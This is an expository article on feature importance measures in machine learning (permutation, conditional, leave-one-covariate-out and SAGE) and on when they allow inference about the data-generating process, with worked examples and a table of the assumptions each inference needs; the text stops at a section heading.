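# Feature importance and the data-generating process: which models support the inference, and why loss-optimality matters

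## What feature importance measures, and what a loss-optimal model is

Feature importance methods give each input of a predictive model a number that measures how much it helps predict an outcome. A hospital can use these numbers to find measurements it can stop paying for. Scientists also train a flexible model, such as a random forest (an average over many decision trees) or a neural network, rank its inputs by importance, and treat the ranking as a finding about the world, for example about which genes bear on a disease.

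*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a data scientist who wants to learn how weather and calendar relate to daily bicycle rentals. She has a public data set of 731 days and 12 features, and a random forest with default settings accounts for 90% of the variance in rentals on test data. She then computes feature importance with two standard methods. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since data collection began are in the top six under both methods, but in different orders. The forest's accuracy does not settle which order, if either, describes bicycle rentals, and practitioners have no agreed way to decide. The paper cites a study in which users from industry and science chose among explanation methods mostly on superficial grounds, such as the year of publication or a match with what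 they already believed.

### Models, risk and the best possible prediction

The data-generating process is the unknown joint distribution of the features $X = (X_1, \dots, X_p)$ and the target $Y$, the quantity to predict. This distribution determines how well humidity predicts rentals, for example, but it doesn't specify the causal structure, so it doesn't determine what would happen to rentals if someone changed the humidity.

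A learner is a training procedure. Given a sample, it returns a model, a fitted function $\hat f$ that turns feature values into a prediction. The model class is the set of functions the learner can return; for ordinary linear regression, that means all weighted sums of the features plus a constant. A loss function $L(y, \hat y)$ puts a price on predicting $\hat y$ when the truth is $y$, and the risk of a model is its expected loss on new data from the same distribution:

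$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}[L(Y, f(X))].$$

A loss-optimal model $f^*$ has the lowest risk of any function, inside or outside the model class. The excess risk of a fitted model $\hat f$ is $R(\hat f) - R(f^*)$.

For squared loss, $L(y, \hat y) = (y - \hat y)^2$, a short calculation identifies the optimum. Fix a feature value $x$, and add and subtract the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$ inside the square. The cross term vanishes, because deviations of $Y$ from its conditional mean average to zero, and what remains is

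$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - f(x))^2 \mid X = x] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X = x) + (\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x] - f(x))^2.$$

The choice of $f$ has no effect on the variance term. The other term is zero exactly when $f(x)$ equals the conditional mean, so $f^*(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$. Averaging over $x$ then gives an exact expression for the excess risk, which Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, make the basis of their comparison of importance measures:

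$$R(f) - R(f^*) = \mathbb{E}[(f(X) - f^*(X))^2].$$

Excess risk under squared loss is therefore the mean squared distance between the model and the conditional mean. Test data cannot determine this distance, because they only give an estimate of the total risk, which is excess risk plus an unknown amount of noise. The tenth of the variance that the bicycle forest does not explain may be noise, in which case the forest is optimal, or it may be structure that the forest missed. This average also covers only the support, the region of feature space where the data distribution puts probability, so a loss-optimal model can take any values for feature combinations that never occur.

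Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the loss-optimal model is the whole conditional distribution $P(Y \mid X = x)$. The model returns a probability $q(y \mid x)$ for each class, and the loss is $-\log q(Y \mid X)$. The expected loss at $x$ equals the entropy of the true conditional distribution plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that distribution to $q$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the expected loss is lowest when $q$ equals the true distribution. The choice of loss can therefore determine whether the optimal model depends on a feature. For example, a feature that changes the spread of $Y$ but not its mean affects an optimum that describes the full distribution, but not the squared-loss optimum.

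### Where excess risk comes from

A small artificial process makes the definitions concrete. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent standard normal variables, and let

$$Y = X_1 + X_2^2 + \varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of the features, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The loss-optimal model under squared loss is $f^*(x) = x_1 + x_2^2$, and its risk is $\sigma^2$.

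*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) splits the excess risk of a trained model into three parts, following a standard decomposition in learning theory. Approximation error is the excess risk of the best function in the model class. In the example, linear regression on $X_1$ and $X_2$ has a large approximation error. Because $X_2$ is uncorrelated with its own square, the best linear function is $x_1 + 1$, which ignores $X_2$ and has an excess risk of 2. Such a class is misspecified, meaning it does not contain the loss-optimal model, so no amount of data will bring the excess risk to zero.

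Estimation error comes from the finite sample. A regression on $x_1$ and $x_2^2$ contains the optimum, but its three estimated coefficients (the constant and the two slopes) differ slightly from the true values. In large samples, this increases the loss by about $3\sigma^2/n$ on average, or one hundredth of the noise variance for 300 observations. Richer model classes tend to have less approximation error and more estimation error, since they have more to estimate from the same data.

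Optimisation error arises when training does not find the best fit to the sample. Because a neural network starts from random weights, two training runs on the same data can produce different functions with similar accuracy. Paillard and colleagues connect this part of the error with the Rashomon effect, in which similarly accurate models give conflicting explanations. The Rashomon set of a model class contains the models whose risk is within a stated margin of the lowest in the class.

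### Four ways to take a feature away

Most importance measures compare prediction risk with and without a feature, but they differ in what "without" means. This matters because a feature can be informative in more than one sense. It has a marginal association with $Y$ if it is informative on its own, and a conditional association if it is informative beyond a stated set of other features. Ewald and colleagues show with two toy cases that neither implies the other. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are fair coin flips and $Y$ records whether they differ, neither flip alone helps predict $Y$, but together they determine it. If $Y$ equals $X_1$ and $X_2$ is a noisy copy of $X_1$, then $X_2$ predicts $Y$ well on its own but adds nothing once $X_1$ is available.

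Permutation feature importance (PFI) goes back to work on random forests by the statistician Leo Breiman in 2001. The analyst keeps the fitted model, shuffles the column of feature $j$ across the rows of the data, and records the rise in risk:

$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}[L(Y, \hat f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))] - \mathbb{E}[L(Y, \hat f(X))].$$

Here $X_{-j}$ stands for all features except $X_j$, and $\tilde X_j$ has the same distribution as $X_j$ but is independent of everything else. Shuffling breaks the feature's link to both $Y$ and the other features. PFI takes little compute because it requires no second model. Shuffling can also create rows that could not occur, such as a July day with January's temperature.

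Conditional feature importance (CFI) has the same formula with a different replacement. The analyst redraws $X_j$ from its distribution given the other features, so that July days receive July temperatures. This removes only the information that $X_j$ holds beyond the other features. CFI needs no second model of $Y$, but it needs a model of $X_j$ given $X_{-j}$. One way to redraw $X_j$ is to regress it on the other features, shuffle the residuals, and add them back to the fitted values. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) proves that this method approaches the correct conditional distribution if the regression is consistent and its error term is independent of the other features. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that offers alternatives built on normal distributions, decision trees and random forests.

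Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) deletes the column and trains again. If $\hat f_{-j}$ is the model that the same learner returns without feature $j$,

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}[L(Y, \hat f_{-j}(X_{-j}))] - \mathbb{E}[L(Y, \hat f(X))].$$

The second model can use the remaining features to compensate for the missing one, so a feature with a good substitute scores low. This method requires one extra training run per feature.

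Shapley additive global importance (SAGE) considers every possible set of available features. It borrows a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players. For a subset $S$ of the features, let $\hat f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[\hat f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ be the fitted model's prediction averaged over the features outside $S$, and let $v(S)$ be the reduction in risk that $\hat f_S$ achieves over the constant prediction $\mathbb{E}[\hat f(X)]$. Then

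$$\mathrm{SAGE}_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,p\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p - |S| - 1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The weights correspond to adding the features one at a time in random order and recording how much the risk falls when $j$ is added. SAGE averages features out of a single fitted model, so it requires no refitting. However, the conditional version in the formula requires the distribution of the missing features given the present ones, for every subset. A marginal version needs less computation because it draws the missing features independently of the present ones, but like PFI, it can produce impossible combinations of feature values.

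### The example at the optimum, and a factor of two

In the example, we can compute the four measures exactly by replacing $\hat f$ with the loss-optimal model and, for LOCO, $\hat f_{-j}$ with the best model without the feature. Without $X_1$, the best prediction is $x_2^2$, which leaves $X_1$ and the noise unexplained, so the risk is $1 + \sigma^2$. Subtracting the full model's risk of $\sigma^2$ gives a LOCO of 1 for $X_1$. Without $X_2$, the best prediction is $x_1 + 1$, because the square of a standard normal variable has mean 1. That square has variance 2, so the risk is $2 + \sigma^2$ and the LOCO for $X_2$ is 2.

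If we shuffle $X_1$ without refitting the model, the prediction error becomes $X_1 - \tilde X_1 + \varepsilon$. $X_1$ and $\tilde X_1$ are independent and each have variance 1, so PFI is 2. For $X_2$, the error contains $X_2^2 - \tilde X_2^2$, which has variance $2 + 2$, so PFI is 4. CFI has the same values because the features are independent, which makes redrawing $X_j$ given the other feature the same as shuffling it.

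CFI is double LOCO because the two measures compare the full prediction with different baselines. LOCO uses the average prediction over the missing feature, which is the best prediction without it. CFI uses one random draw from the same distribution. If $A$ and $A'$ are independent draws with variance $v$, the expected squared distance from $A$ to its mean is $v$, and from $A$ to $A'$ it is $2v$. Losing the feature accounts for the first $v$, and using a wrong value of it adds the second.

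Reyero Lobo and colleagues give the general rule for CFI under squared loss. If the analyst redraws the feature $m$ times and averages the $m$ predictions before computing the loss, the score tends to $1 + 1/m$ times the LOCO value. One redraw gives a factor of 2, and a hundred give 1.01. Many programs instead repeat the shuffle and average the resulting scores, which steadies the estimate but leaves the factor at 2 because each score already includes it. The rule also corrects a theorem in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019), which states that the conditional and leave-one-out measures coincide. Paillard and colleagues write that CFI targets the same quantity as LOCO, which is true up to this factor. A constant factor doesn't change a ranking, but it matters when comparing a CFI score from one study with a LOCO score from another.

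The quantity behind both measures has a longer history in the analysis of computer simulations, where it goes by the name of total Sobol index. It is the expected variance of the optimal prediction given all the other features:

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(f^*(X) \mid X_{-j})\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{CFI}_j.$$

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, collect these and several other expressions for the index in one theorem. They infer that sorting methods by whether they refit, perturb or average hides that some of them estimate the same quantity. The first expression in the theorem uses the variance of $Y$ instead of the variance of $f^*(X)$, which would add the noise variance to every feature's score. The other expressions agree with the formula above. Dividing the index by the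 variance of $Y$ gives the drop in the best attainable $R^2$ when the feature is missing. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the total variance in the example is 4. A quarter of it depends on $X_1$, half depends on $X_2$, and the remaining quarter is noise, so the best attainable $R^2$ is 0.75.

SAGE also gives 1 and 2, because adding $X_1$ lowers the risk by 1 whether or not $X_2$ is already present, and adding $X_2$ always lowers it by 2. LOCO and SAGE agree here, but Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) note in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* that such measures coincide only in special cases, such as additive models with independent features. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else changes, the optimal model is still $x_1 + x_2^2$, but three of the four measures change.

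| Measure at the optimum | $X_1$, independent | $X_2$, independent | $X_1$, correlation 0.8 | $X_2$, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 1 | 2 | 0.36 | 1.18 |
| CFI | 2 | 4 | 0.72 | 2.36 |
| PFI | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| SAGE (conditional) | 1 | 2 | 1.09 | 1.91 |

LOCO and CFI fall because each feature can now partly replace the other. Shuffling does not depend on the correlation, so PFI does not change and is no longer a fixed multiple of LOCO. The SAGE values still add up to 3, the total reduction in risk, with the shared part divided between the features.

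Researchers disagree about whether correlated features should share credit. If $Y$ depends on one feature alone and a second has a correlation of 0.6 with it, the second receives 18% of the explained variance under SAGE and nothing under LOCO. Reyero Lobo and colleagues consider the 18% misleading for science, because removing that feature would not reduce accuracy. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen reply in effect that a proxy does help whenever the original is unavailable, so crediting it is not a mistake. Both are right about the quantity they have in mind. *Null importance* (2026) concludes that nobody should benchmark two methods against each other without knowing that they share a notion of relevance. The bicycle analyst's conflicting lists need not mean that anything went wrong, since PFI and LOCO would disagree on correlated features even with a perfect model.

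### One model, one learner, or the process

All the values above are for the loss-optimal model. A researcher has some other model, and *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) points out that a feature's PFI can differ between models. Burk and colleagues distinguish three possible targets of an importance analysis. Fitted-model importance is how much one model relies on a feature. Learner importance is the average reliance over the models that a learner produces from samples of a given size. Population importance is computed from loss-optimal models and is a property of the data-generating process alone.

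The three importances can differ even in the independent version of the example. Suppose a regression on $x_1$ and $x_2^2$ returns the coefficients 0.9 and 1.1 instead of 1 and 1. Its PFI scores are exactly twice the coefficient of $x_1$ and four times the coefficient of $x_2^2$, or 1.8 and 4.4. These scores are correct for this model. Another sample would give other coefficients, but least squares is unbiased here, so the scores would average 2 and 4 over many samples, and learner importance would equal population importance. Many learners shrink coefficients towards zero to gain stability. If such a learner's coefficient for $x_1$ averaged 0.8, its learner importance for $x_1$ would be 1.6, however many samples were averaged.

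Linear regression without the squared term is worse. The PFI of $X_2$ is exactly zero for every model it could return, because $X_2$ has no linear relation to $Y$. Fitted-model importance and learner importance agree perfectly across samples, but both are zero for the feature that matters most, so stable scores are not evidence that the model class is adequate.

*Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance to the Data Generating Process* (Molnar, Freiesleben, König and colleagues, 2023) treats permutation feature importance (PFI) as an estimator of a quantity in the data-generating process, and proposes a learner-PFI that repeats the training on resampled data. An interval that reflects only the shuffling and the finite test set describes one fixed model. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) explains that this interval is too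 narrow for inference about the process because it omits the variation from training. Refitting captures that variation but not approximation error, which every refit shares.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen write the total error of an importance estimate as the sum of two gaps. The first is between population importance and the importance that would be computed from the fitted models with unlimited test data. The second, the sampling error, is between that value and the one computed from the actual test data. A larger test set shrinks only the sampling error. The first gap generally closes only as the fitted models approach the optimum.

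### Why the scores need fresh data

Risk is expected loss on new data, and a model's loss on its own training data can be a very poor estimate of it. The nearest-neighbour model, which predicts for each case the outcome of the most similar training case, is an extreme example. Suppose its only feature is continuous and unrelated to $Y$. On the training data, every case is its own nearest neighbour, so the loss is zero. Shuffling the feature matches each outcome with the outcome of some other case, and the expected squared loss rises to twice the variance of $Y$. PFI computed on the training data is therefore high, even though the feature is pure noise. On new data, the expected loss is twice the variance of $Y$ both before and after the shuffle, so PFI is correctly zero in expectation.

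Less extreme learners also fit some of the noise in their training data. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) recommends computing PFI on test data because the measure is based on model error, and Ewald and colleagues extend this advice to all loss-based measures. When there is too little data for a separate test set, the analyst can use cross-fitting, which means fitting a model on part of the data, evaluating it on the rest, and rotating until every observation has been used for evaluation. Each rotation produces a different model, so the averaged score is closer to learner importance than to the importance of any single fit. Fresh data help the analyst avoid mistaking memorised noise for signal, but they do not reduce the model's excess risk, so the straight-line regression still gives $X_2$ a PFI of zero however large the test set is.

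Population importance requires a loss-optimal model, and nobody can be sure of having one. Burk and colleagues describe the usual substitute, a strong learner that searches over many model classes or combines them into one predictor. They concede that in practice this comes very close to estimating learner importance with more computation. Such predictors may reduce excess risk, but they are also among the most complex models, and researchers disagree about whether that complexity helps or harms interpretation. Ewald and colleagues, who proved many of the results that link importance scores to associations in the data, observe that most of those results assume a loss-optimal model and that constructing one with certainty is "virtually impossible". Researchers can apply the formulas to any model, so Ewald and colleagues ask which model classes they should use if the goal is inference about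 the data-generating process.

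## Conceptual arguments: what a model can tell about the process behind the data

In a classical scientific model, each part stands for something in the world. Newton's law of gravitation has symbols for two masses and the distance between them, so a physicist who has fitted the model can read off a mass. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, call such models elementwise representational. They ask how scientists can learn about a phenomenon from a model that lacks this property.

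Their running example is a researcher, Laura, who wants to know how pupils' language skills relate to their skills in mathematics. She has data on pupils in Portuguese schools, with grades on a scale from 0 to 20. A linear regression of the mathematics grade on the Portuguese grade $x_p$ gives

$$\hat f(x_p) = 10.46 + 0.77\,(x_p - 12.55).$$

Both coefficients can be interpreted. A pupil with the average Portuguese grade, 12.55, has an expected mathematics grade of 10.46, and each additional point in Portuguese is associated with another 0.77 points in mathematics (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91). These interpretations depend on the assumption that the relation is linear.

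Laura then trains a three-layer neural network on all the available features, and the mean squared error on test data falls from 16.0 to 8.9. In grade points, the typical error falls from 4 to about 3. The network also has many more features than the earlier model, and a linear regression on all of them might have done as well, so the improvement doesn't show that she needed a flexible model class. But she can no longer interpret each weight on its own, because a large weight in the network's first layer may raise the prediction, lower it or make no difference, depending on all the other weights.

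Freiesleben and colleagues think closer study of a network's weights is unlikely to restore their meaning. They cite a unit in an image-recognition network that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. Dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches off units, even discourages networks from storing a concept in one place. They conclude that only the whole model, as a function from features to predictions, can represent the phenomenon. What it represents depends on the loss, because each loss has its own optimum. For absolute error, the optimum is the conditional median. A network close to the optimum therefore approximates a specific property of the data-generating process, whatever the values of its weights.

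Freiesleben and colleagues also attribute much of the controversy over importance measures to confusion between two reasons for analysing a model. An auditor wants to know how the model behaves for any input, including inputs that never occur, while a scientist cares only about behaviour that corresponds to something in the world.

### From a question to an estimate with uncertainty

Their procedure has five steps and begins with the phenomenon. Laura first writes her question as a formula: what is $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p = x_p]$, the expected mathematics grade given the Portuguese grade? Next she checks whether the loss-optimal model could answer it. That model uses all the features, so she has to average the others out:

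$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p = x_p] = \mathbb{E}[f^*(X) \mid X_p = x_p].$$

She can use the optimal model to answer the question if she also knows how the other features are distributed at each Portuguese grade. If she could not answer it even with the optimal model, no fitted model would let her.

In the third step, she applies the same averaging to the network instead of $f^*$. Freiesleben and colleagues require this operation to be continuous, so that a model close to $f^*$ gives an answer close to the true one. They measure closeness by the expected loss between the two models' predictions, which under squared loss is the excess risk. Loss-optimality matters conceptually because a small enough excess risk guarantees a nearly correct answer if the operation is continuous.

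The fourth step is estimation from finite data. Laura groups the pupils by Portuguese grade and averages the network's predictions in each group. Some grades are rare, so she adds six copies of the data with the Portuguese grade shifted by one, two or three points in either direction, assuming that pupils' performance and teachers' marking vary by about that much. In the resulting curve, the mathematics grade depends strongly on the Portuguese grade only when the Portuguese grade is between 8 and 17.

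Finally, Laura quantifies the model error, which is the difference between the network's answer and the optimal model's, and the estimation error, which comes from the finite evaluation data. Most of her uncertainty is model error, and her intervals are wide below 8 and above 17, where she has few pupils. An interval that covers both errors requires an unbiased learner, one whose models average out to $f^*$ over many training sets. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that nobody can test this assumption, and learners that shrink their coefficients violate it by design.

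Even unbiased predictions would not guarantee unbiased importance scores. Laura's curve is an average of predictions, so errors that cancel across training sets also cancel in the curve. The total Sobol index, however, is a variance, so it can't be negative. If an analyst computes it directly from a fitted model, any noise in how the model uses an irrelevant feature pushes the score above zero, and no other training set can give a negative score to offset the error.

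The procedure is not always worthwhile. Laura's question involves only two variables, so she could average the mathematics grades directly, and Freiesleben and colleagues advise against using a model when a more reliable method exists. They think the procedure is mainly useful when the features are easy to collect but $Y$ is expensive to measure or lies in the future.

Some importance measures fit this scheme. How much worse the best prediction would be without a feature is a question about the process, and Freiesleben and colleagues match it with CFI, which answers it up to the factor of two. They match SAGE with the question of a feature's fair share. Ordinary PFI is missing from their list because shuffling creates unrealistic data. An example from König (2023), in *If Interpretability Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, shows how much this can matter. Let $Y$ equal $X_1$ plus noise,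 and let $X_2$ and $X_3$ be unrelated to $Y$ but nearly identical, differing only by noise of variance 0.01. Consider the model

$$\hat f(x) = x_1 + x_2 - x_3.$$

The last two terms almost cancel, so the excess risk is only 0.01. If all the features have a variance of about 1, shuffling $X_2$ breaks the cancellation and gives it a PFI of 2, the same as for $X_1$. An auditor should know this, since the model will fail if $X_2$ and $X_3$ ever diverge, but reading the PFI as a statement about the process gives a false conclusion. Making $X_2$ and $X_3$ more alike brings the excess risk as close to zero as we like but leaves the PFI at 2. CFI is zero for $X_2$ because redrawing it given $X_3$ preserves the cancellation.

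### The objection that importance is an artefact

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, entirely reject the inference from feature importance to the data-generating process. Drawing on fifteen years of applied machine learning in government, they call feature importance "an artifact of the algorithm, not a property of the system" in the tenth of their thirteen theses. They argue that an importance score describes how one algorithm distributed its predictive capacity among the variables at one moment, and that a different algorithm gives a different ranking.

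This objection applies to two of the three targets that Burk and colleagues distinguish, fitted-model importance and learner importance, but not to population importance, whose definition does not involve an algorithm. If two algorithms give different rankings under the same measure, at most one ranking is right about the process, but there can still be a right one. The objection still matters in practice because a researcher only ever has fitted models and cannot tell by inspection which part of a ranking comes from the algorithm. It is then a claim about the size of the model error, which will differ from case to case.

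Other arguments in the essay do apply to population importance. De Unánue and Sobrino note that the best model of a system depends on which features are observed. The LOCO of temperature for bicycle rentals would drop if the data set included a second thermometer. They also object that importance is an average over a population and gives an official little information about the individual whose case they must decide. Deploying a model can also change the distribution. When a prosecutor's office ranks cases by a model's score, the high-ranking cases get more attention, which affects their outcomes, so importance computed before deployment no longer describes the current process.

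These last two points concern decisions about people. De Unánue and Sobrino limit their theses to institutional decision support and exempt sciences such as astronomy, where the distribution is stable and predictions do not feed back into it. In those fields, the dependence on the chosen features and the practical problem of model error remain.

### Important variables with a score of zero

*Misspecification and Unreliable Interpretations in Psychology and Social Science* (2020), by the psychologist and machine-learning researcher Matthew Vowels, recommended flexible models with explainability tools for the exploratory stage of research. His later paper, *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning* (2022), warns against this use because a variable can be central to a system and strongly correlated with the outcome, yet receive almost no importance.

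The evidence is a simulation with eight features and 10,000 observations. The equations that matter most are

$$D = -2X + U_D, \quad K = A + U_K, \quad Y = 2K - D + U_Y, \quad H = 0.5\,Y + U_H,$$

where each $U$ is independent noise. $X$ affects $Y$ through $D$, and raising $X$ by one unit raises $Y$ by two on average. The correlation between $X$ and $Y$ is 0.92. Vowels trained a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network on all eight features. The scores were the regression coefficients, the forest's built-in importance (the reduction in training error from splits on a feature) and Shapley values that divide up each prediction. By all of them, a researcher would have dismissed $X$. The regression and the network had $K$, $D$ and $H$ at the top, while the forest's scores were high for $H$ alone.

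Once $D$ and $K$ are available, $X$ carries no further information about $Y$, so its LOCO and CFI are zero even for the loss-optimal model. Its low score is therefore not a failure of the models, and Vowels's objection also applies to population importance if the measure is conditional. The objection does not apply to SAGE, which gives a weight of one eighth to the case where no other feature is present. In that case $X$ accounts for 85% of the variance of $Y$. No other contribution can be negative at the optimum, so SAGE attributes more than a tenth of the variance to $X$.

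The forest's low scores for $K$ and $D$, by contrast, come from the forest and its scoring rule. The equations imply that the optimal prediction is $K - D/2 + H$ and that the population LOCO is 0.020 for $H$, 0.012 for $D$, 0.007 for $K$ and zero for the other five features. The objection here therefore applies only to fitted-model importance. The best model that uses $H$ alone has an excess risk of 0.02, or 0.3% of the variance of $Y$. This would look negligible in any report of test accuracy, but it is larger than the importance of either feature that the model leaves out, so whether an excess risk is small enough depends on the size of the importance in question.

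Vowels recommends two alternatives for exploration. One is the mutual information between each feature and $Y$, which measures any kind of marginal association. It would detect $X$ but miss features that are informative only together, like the two coin flips in the earlier example. The other is causal discovery, a family of algorithms that reconstruct parts of a causal graph from the conditional independences in the data. Several graphs can imply the same independences, so these algorithms often can't determine the direction of some arrows.

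### Five meanings of "irrelevant"

Whether a score of zero for $X$ is a mistake depends on what zero should mean. *Null importance* gives five definitions of an irrelevant feature. The table applies them to two features of Vowels's simulation, using the loss-optimal model and a model class that contains it.

| Sense | A feature is irrelevant if | $X$ | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | the model's output never changes with it | irrelevant | relevant |
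| Marginal | it is independent of $Y$ | relevant | relevant |
| Conditional | it is independent of $Y$ given all other features | irrelevant | relevant |
| Risk-based | the lowest risk in the model class is the same without it | irrelevant | relevant |
| Causal | setting it to any value leaves the distribution of $Y$ unchanged | relevant | irrelevant |

The functional definition depends only on the prediction function, while the marginal, conditional and causal definitions depend only on the data-generating process. Risk-based irrelevance, which LOCO targets, depends on the distribution, the loss and the model class. *Null importance* gives an example in which the result depends on the model class. Let $X_1$ be uniform between $-1$ and $1$, let $X_2 = X_1^2$, and let $Y = X_2$. A linear model with both features predicts $Y$ perfectly. Without $X_2$, the best linear model is the constant $1/3$,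 whose risk is the full variance of $Y$, $4/45$. $X_2$ therefore has the highest possible importance in the linear class, but it has zero importance in a class that includes squares, because those models can compute $X_2$ from $X_1$.

Both results are correct and free of estimation error. The result for the linear class shows whether $X_2$ helps a linear model, while the result for the richer class shows whether $X_2$ carries information that $X_1$ lacks. A restrictive class can also make a relevant feature look unimportant, as the straight-line regression did in the earlier example. The risk-based and conditional definitions coincide if the class contains the true conditional distribution and only that distribution minimizes the loss. Theorems about importance scores assume this kind of condition. This is a reason to base inference about the process on classes rich enough that enlarging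 them would not change the answer.

### A symptom that predicts a disease

The feature $H$ is an effect of $Y$, like a symptom of a disease. König uses medical diagnosis to explain why such a feature can be important for prediction but useless for treatment. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, and that fever occurs in 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. With fever as the only feature, the loss-optimal model predicts a 47% probability of disease for patients with fever and 2.4% for those without. Fever accounts for 31% of the variance in disease, so its population importance is substantial. If a doctor then gives every patient a drug that suppresses fever, the model predicts 2.4% for everyone, but 10% are still sick.

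A better model would not help. Suppose that 17% of people have an exposure that shares no causes with the disease and raises the risk of disease from 2.4% to 47%. This exposure has the same joint distribution with the disease as fever does, so the loss-optimal model and every importance score are also the same. Yet removing the exposure would cut the disease rate from 10% to 2.4%, while removing the fever would not change it. No quantity that depends only on the joint distribution can distinguish the two cases.

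An experiment can supply the missing knowledge. *Null importance* proves that marginal and causal irrelevance are equivalent if researchers assign the values of a feature at random. The proof also assumes that the observed outcome is the one the assigned value would produce, and that every value of interest occurs.

Without an experiment, researchers need a causal graph, which shows which variables directly affect others. They can then look for a set of features that satisfies the backdoor criterion, meaning that it blocks every non-causal path that enters the variable they want to change and contains none of that variable's effects. Within groups that share the same values of these features, the association is causal, and averaging over the groups gives the overall effect. In König's example, mosquitoes in Sweden are associated with high tourism income because both peak in summer. Comparing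 only observations from the same season shows that mosquitoes deter tourists.

Importance analyses usually include every feature that improves prediction, which can violate this criterion. In Vowels's simulation, $D$ carries the whole effect of $X$, so including it hides that effect, and including $H$ distorts it. When Vowels removed $D$, its noisy copy $G$, and $H$, the score of $X$ became high in both the regression and the network. The causal graph gave the reason to drop those three features and keep $K$, since predictive accuracy alone would have favoured keeping them all. Laura also needs more than predictive accuracy to find out whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve mathematics grades. She would have to assign the tutoring at random, or know and measure enough of what affects both tutoring and mathematics grades to block every non-causal path between them.

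## Proofs for loss-optimal models

Even without an experiment, Laura may learn from importance scores whether the two grades are associated. She would want to infer an association from a non-zero score and no association from a score of zero. Ewald and colleagues worked out when these inferences are valid for most of the scores in common use. They usually require the model to be loss-optimal. CFI is partly exempt from this requirement, while for PFI even a loss-optimal model is not enough. All the results concern exact scores, computed with unlimited test data. In a finite sample hardly any score is exactly zero, so an analyst also needs a statistical test before applying the results.

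### What a score implies about association

Besides the four measures already introduced, the results cover variants that isolate one kind of association. Leave-one-covariate-in (LOCI) trains a model on $X_j$ alone and measures how much it improves on the best constant prediction. The SAGE value function $v(\{j\})$ measures the same improvement without retraining, by averaging the other features out of the full model. Like SAGE, it has a conditional and a marginal version. The surplus $v(G \cup \{j\}) - v(G)$ is the further improvement from adding $X_j$ to a chosen set $G$ of other features. The analyst can also measure it by refitting with and without $X_j$.

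*Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a score, RFI, that redraws $X_j$ from its distribution given a set of variables $G$. RFI equals PFI when $G$ is empty and CFI when $G$ contains all the other features. $G$ may also contain variables that the model was not trained on.

In the table, "optimal" means optimal under squared loss or cross-entropy, with the score computed under the same loss. "CE-optimal" means optimal under cross-entropy only.

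| Score of $X_j$ | Non-zero implies | Assumptions for this | Zero implies | Assumptions for this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFI | marginal association | $X_j$ independent of the other features given $Y$ | no marginal association | CE-optimal model; $X_j$ independent of the other features, both overall and given $Y$ |
| Marginal SAGE value function | marginal association | optimal model; $X_j$ independent of the other features | no marginal association | CE-optimal model; $X_j$ independent of the other features |
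| Conditional SAGE value function, LOCI | marginal association | optimal model | no marginal association | CE-optimal model |
| CFI | association given all other features | none | no association given all other features | CE-optimal model |
| LOCO, surplus SAGE given all other features | association given all other features | optimal models | no association given all other features | CE-optimal models |
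| RFI given $G$ | association given $G$ | $X_j$ independent of the features outside $G$, given $G$ and $Y$ | no association given $G$ | CE-optimal model; $X_j$ independent of the features outside $G$, both given $G$ and given $G$ and $Y$ |
| Surplus SAGE or refitting given $G$ | association given $G$ | optimal models | no association given $G$ | CE-optimal models |
| Conditional SAGE | association given at least one set of other features | optimal model | no association given any set of other features | CE-optimal model |

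According to the table, PFI indicates marginal association only if the other features are independent of $X_j$ among cases with the same outcome. The marginal SAGE value function also requires independent features, because it too combines values that may not occur together. The conditional SAGE value function and LOCI require no assumptions about the features, but they do require an optimal model, which for LOCI means the best possible prediction from $X_j$ alone. Ewald and colleagues point out, however, that for a question about two variables, a direct test of independence may be simpler than any importance score.

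CFI, LOCO and the surplus given all other features are harder tests, of whether $X_j$ adds anything to the rest of the data. Unlike the other two, CFI supports this conclusion from a non-zero score without any assumption about the model or the features. RFI and the surplus given $G$ test the same thing for a smaller set of features, for instance whether a new blood test adds anything to the three a clinic already uses. RFI again needs an assumption about the remaining features, while the surplus needs optimal models. A conditional SAGE value combines all these tests, so a non-zero value implies an association given some set of other features, possibly the empty set, but doesn't identify the set. Ewald and colleagues give no rule for marginal SAGE.

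An inference from a zero score always requires more than an inference from a non-zero one. In every row, it requires a model that is optimal under cross-entropy, and optimality under squared loss is not enough.

### Why CFI is zero for an irrelevant feature under any model

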